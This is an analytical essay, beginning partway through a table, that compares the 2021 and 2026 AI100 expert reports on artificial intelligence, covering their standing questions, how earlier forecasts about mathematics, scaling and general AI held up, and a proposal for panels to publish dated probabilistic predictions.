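| | SQ10: What are the most pressing dangers? | 3 |
| | SQ11: How has AI affected socioeconomic relationships? | 4 |

Just over half of these pages are about society and government, which fits a charge about everyday life. The panel gave the dangers of AI fewer pages than the opportunities, but it also discussed harms under other questions. In its answer about technical advances, for instance, it mentioned the backlash against face recognition and the ethical problems of recommender systems.

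The panel answered SQ1 with pictures instead of text, placing one in each of the later sections. This suits Littman's idea of the report as a time capsule.

In answer to SQ4, the panel wrote that researchers increasingly saw intelligence as a property of groups as well as individuals, and that they were learning more from brain science and computer models of the mind. Consciousness and the way people combine information from different senses were still largely mysterious. The panel thought insights into both seemed essential for building machines that people would truly judge to be intelligent. SQ4 is therefore mostly a question for psychologists unless engineers need to understand people to build such machines, in which case it belongs in a report on AI.

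### Why the committee wanted fixed questions

The committee wanted the second report, by Littman and colleagues, to set a precedent for all later ones. In the preface, the committee cites Horvitz's remark that it takes at least two points to define a line. An expert assessment shows where AI stands in a given year, and repeating it on the same subjects can show which way AI is moving.

The 2016 layout was poorly suited to reuse because Stone's panel had picked its domains, such as transportation and entertainment, to describe a North American city in 2030. Later panels could have returned to them every five years, but the domains would have been an awkward frame for a worldwide study and would have looked odder as 2030 approached and passed. By contrast, a panel in any year and any country can say what the most important advances in AI are. The drawback is that such a general question lets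 each panel write about different things, whereas two chapters on transportation would at least cover the same subject.

The Standing Committee was fairly tentative in its 2021 charge, which "suggested" the standing questions for the panel to consider and said future panels could "potentially" answer them too. AI100's website now states, "Every five years, we return to the same standing questions". The committee still frames the questions for each report, so it could reword or drop one that was no longer useful.

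Littman's panel could supply only the first of Horvitz's two data points, since nobody had answered these questions in 2016. The 2026 panel supplied the second. Two data points can't show whether progress is speeding up, so readers who want to learn that from these reports will have to wait for the fourth report, due in 2031.

### The workshop questions

In WQ1, the committee asked how AI systems make predictions in high-stakes public settings and what social, organizational and practical matters policymakers must consider when they adopt and govern such systems. The wording implies that an accurate model is not enough. The preface gives the example of predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, where the data may leave out social circumstances that shape people's decisions. The panel's answer is about six pages long and includes the workshop's idea of giving models expiration dates.

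WQ2 is about the main challenges and opportunities in using AI to give physical and emotional care to people in need. The panel's answer, about two pages long, largely followed the workshop, but it allowed that some patients might prefer a robot's help with intimate bodily functions because a robot does not judge them. This qualification is useful because it starts from what a patient might want, whereas much of the workshop's discussion had started from what care is.

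The committee did not design the two workshop questions, on care and on prediction by public agencies, for reuse. The 2026 report has two "deep dives" in addition to its standing questions, and none of its 12 main takeaways is about either topic. Unless a later committee asks the workshop questions again, nobody will be able to track how the answers change over time. That is a pity in the case of care, because companion chatbots have become far more capable since 2021.

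### How the panel checked the 2016 report

Since the first panel had not answered the standing questions, Littman's panel compared the two reports in the annotations. There it criticized Stone's panel for arguing with "abstract descriptions" of a better future. The 2016 passage on predictive policing fits this criticism, because Stone's panel hoped that "well-deployed" tools might reduce bias but did not say who would deploy them well or how anyone would know.

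Comments like this help readers approach the older text, but they do not settle whether it was right. That can be checked only where the first panel predicted something definite, as when it expected self-driving transportation to become commonplace soon. In their answer to SQ2, Littman and colleagues report that the predicted rapid progress toward fully autonomous driving "failed to materialize", although driverless vehicles had begun operating in selected places. The first panel had been too optimistic, but the 2026 panel had to deal mainly with earlier judgments that were too pessimistic.

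### The third report

AI100 published *AI Goes Mainstream* on November 10, 2026. Wooldridge's panel had 12 members, five fewer than Littman's. Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) names Peter Norvig, Sara Hooker and Toby Walsh among the 12. Walsh had also served in 2021. Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan, who work in Germany, were also members, according to idw's German press release *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat, in der Breite angekommen* (2026). Flek and Gurevych specialize in natural language processing, expertise that few on Littman's panel had.

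The new panel also had an easier time meeting. But Rahwan, who directs a research center on humans and machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, said in hpd's German interview *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* that coordinating busy researchers across time zones was a major challenge. He said some of the authors met at a conference in Singapore, but they made the most progress at an intensive writing workshop that Wooldridge organized in Oxford early in 2026. Many rounds of comments followed, including from the Standing Committee, as in 2021.

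The 2026 panel answered 12 standing questions and, as Smith explains, compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. It also listed 12 takeaways, but these do not correspond to the questions. None is about human intelligence, the subject of SQ4, while separate takeaways cover investment in AI infrastructure and the concentration of advanced AI in a few American and Chinese organizations. The takeaways record what the panel most wanted people to know in 2026, so a reader looking for a trend has to compare the two panels' answers to the standing questions.

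### Mathematics, from open challenge to transformed field

In its 2021 answer to SQ3, the panel reviewed the problems that drive AI research. It reported remarkable progress on some, such as answering questions after reading a textbook, translating speech in real time and helping drivers avoid accidents, but said that others, such as "making independent mathematical discoveries", remained open. In the second takeaway of the 2026 report, Wooldridge's panel lists mathematics among the fields that AI is already transforming, along with software development and the creative industries.

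AI systems now make mathematical discoveries of their own, so this challenge has been met. The takeaway doesn't make that clear, since AI could also transform mathematics by searching the literature or checking people's proofs. Someone who read only the two summaries would know that a lot had changed, but not whether machines had done what was missing in 2021. Future panels could easily avoid this by marking each of their predecessors' challenges as met, partly met or still open.

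The older answer is also useful for checking the newer panel's account of what people used to believe. In the English version of the takeaway that Smith reproduces, mathematics, software and the creative industries "were believed to be beyond [AI's] reach". This can't have been the general view among AI experts, because Littman's panel had presented mathematical discovery as a goal that researchers were working toward. The German version from idw is more careful and more plausible, because it attributes the belief to the fields themselves, which would mean the mathematicians, programmers and artists.

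The takeaway on military AI has a similar problem. Wooldridge's panel writes that military AI has gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation" to a transformative force in active conflicts. Its effect on wars has certainly grown, but it was already more than speculation in 2021, when Littman's panel used it as a case study under SQ7.

### General AI and the surprise of scaling

SQ5 is a harder test for the 2021 panel. Its members wrote that the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems", but they saw important progress on three capabilities:

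- learning without people labeling the data, for which transformers had become the standard tool in language processing
- learning to solve problems in many domains without extensive retraining for each
- applying knowledge from one task to a new one

For the last of these, they thought rewarding programs for exploring new parts of a problem was promising. They concluded that AI systems would probably remain very far from human abilities unless engineers tied them more closely to the physical world.

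Much of this holds up well. Transformers, trained on unlabeled text and then used for many tasks, are the basis of the systems that made AI mainstream. Littman's panel identified the right technology more than a year before ChatGPT came out, but underestimated how far it could go without a body or a new idea. Mathematics and software development, two of the fields AI is now transforming, require little contact with the physical world. The panel may still prove right about abilities such as cooking in a stranger's kitchen, but its claim was about human abilities in general.

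The committee had come even closer to asking about scaling, which means improving AI by using more computing power and data, in SQ12. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to build human knowledge into their programs or to rely on general methods that learn from data. The 2021 panel expected a mixture of the two. It noted that general methods were running into limits on computation, model size and data, and suggested that the recent dominance of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, might be ending. The 2026 panel credits scaling, in its first takeaway, with the main advances in generative AI over the following five years.

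The 2021 panel had 17 well-informed members, but Rahwan told hpd that their report, though very positive about the potential for rapid progress, had failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment". He attributed the error to the surprising power of scaling. AI researchers used to think that more intelligent machines would require new scientific insights, as progress usually does. They then discovered that existing ideas could produce much of the improvement if they made the networks bigger and trained them on more data.

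This explains why the forecast was difficult, but the panel had a clue. In mid-2020, a few months before it started work, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, which could perform many tasks after seeing only a few examples. Some researchers concluded that much larger models would be much more capable. Insiders may have found this particularly hard to accept, since people who have spent their careers looking for better ideas have reason to hope that progress depends on them. That is speculation, and many outsiders missed the clue too. But the panel's 17 experts read the same papers and attended the same conferences, so their opinions were not fully independent.

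In his Stanford talk, Wooldridge also considered what this failure suggests about forecasting the next few years, according to Stanford HAI. The lesson could apply to his own panel's first takeaway, which is that scaling is running into shortages of data and computing power, and that the frontier is shifting toward "reasoning" models, which use more computation on a problem before answering. Constantin adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more.

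Littman's panel had also seen limits on computation and data approaching, but scaling still dominated the next five years. The new forecast could still be right, since good training data is finite and the 2026 panel has watched five more years of scaling. But the earlier forecast is a reason to be less confident in the new one than if AI100 had no previous report.

### Comparing answers written by different people

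The best argument for the standing questions is that they make it hard for a panel to avoid discussing mistakes like this. If Wooldridge's panel had been free to choose its own topics, as Stone's was, it could have written a good report on generative AI without mentioning that the previous panel had expected something else. Because the committee keeps asking about general AI, each panel has to write on the subject its predecessor was most likely to get wrong. Most expert groups disband after publishing a report, and nobody is assigned to revisit it.

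The answers are essays by different authors, so a change between two reports may reflect a change in the world or a change of panel. In answer to SQ10, on the most pressing dangers, the 2021 panel wrote about "techno-solutionism" (treating AI as a cure for problems that are not technical), disinformation, statistical reasoning in criminal justice and discrimination in medicine. The 2026 takeaways include the abuse of AI in cybersecurity and the emergence of risks that people once considered pure science fiction. AI systems certainly became more dangerous in those five years, but Littman's panel, with its many social scientists, might also have chosen different dangers from Wooldridge's in the same year. A reader can't tell from the two texts alone how much of the difference comes from each cause.

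Small differences in wording also make the comparison harder. Wooldridge said in a statement that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to "an everyday reality". Littman's panel had said that *fully general* AI was far off. Both statements could be true, depending on how strictly one interprets "fully".

The project's founders could defend the use of essays by saying that AI100 never meant its panels to measure anything, since the AI Index publishes numbers every year. That defense is fair for discussions of what governments should do or how the public feels, but weaker for forecasts. The Index tracks what has happened, and the standing questions do not require a panel to say how likely a specific event is by a specific date, so a panel can be vague without anyone noticing. In the longer German version of the second takeaway, Wooldridge's panel expects that other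 fields that consider themselves immune to AI may soon change fundamentally, but it does not name one. In the last takeaway, it says that the next five years should surprise us just as much at the current pace. The 2031 panel will have trouble showing that either prediction was wrong.

It would help if each panel attached a page of dated predictions to its essays, with every member giving probabilities separately and the panel publishing the spread. The next panel could then see what its predecessors expected, how sure they were, and whether one or two members had been right when the majority was wrong, which an agreed text tends to hide. The 2026 panel writes that "few people" predicted where AI would be today, but the 2021 report does not show whether any of them were on that year's panel.
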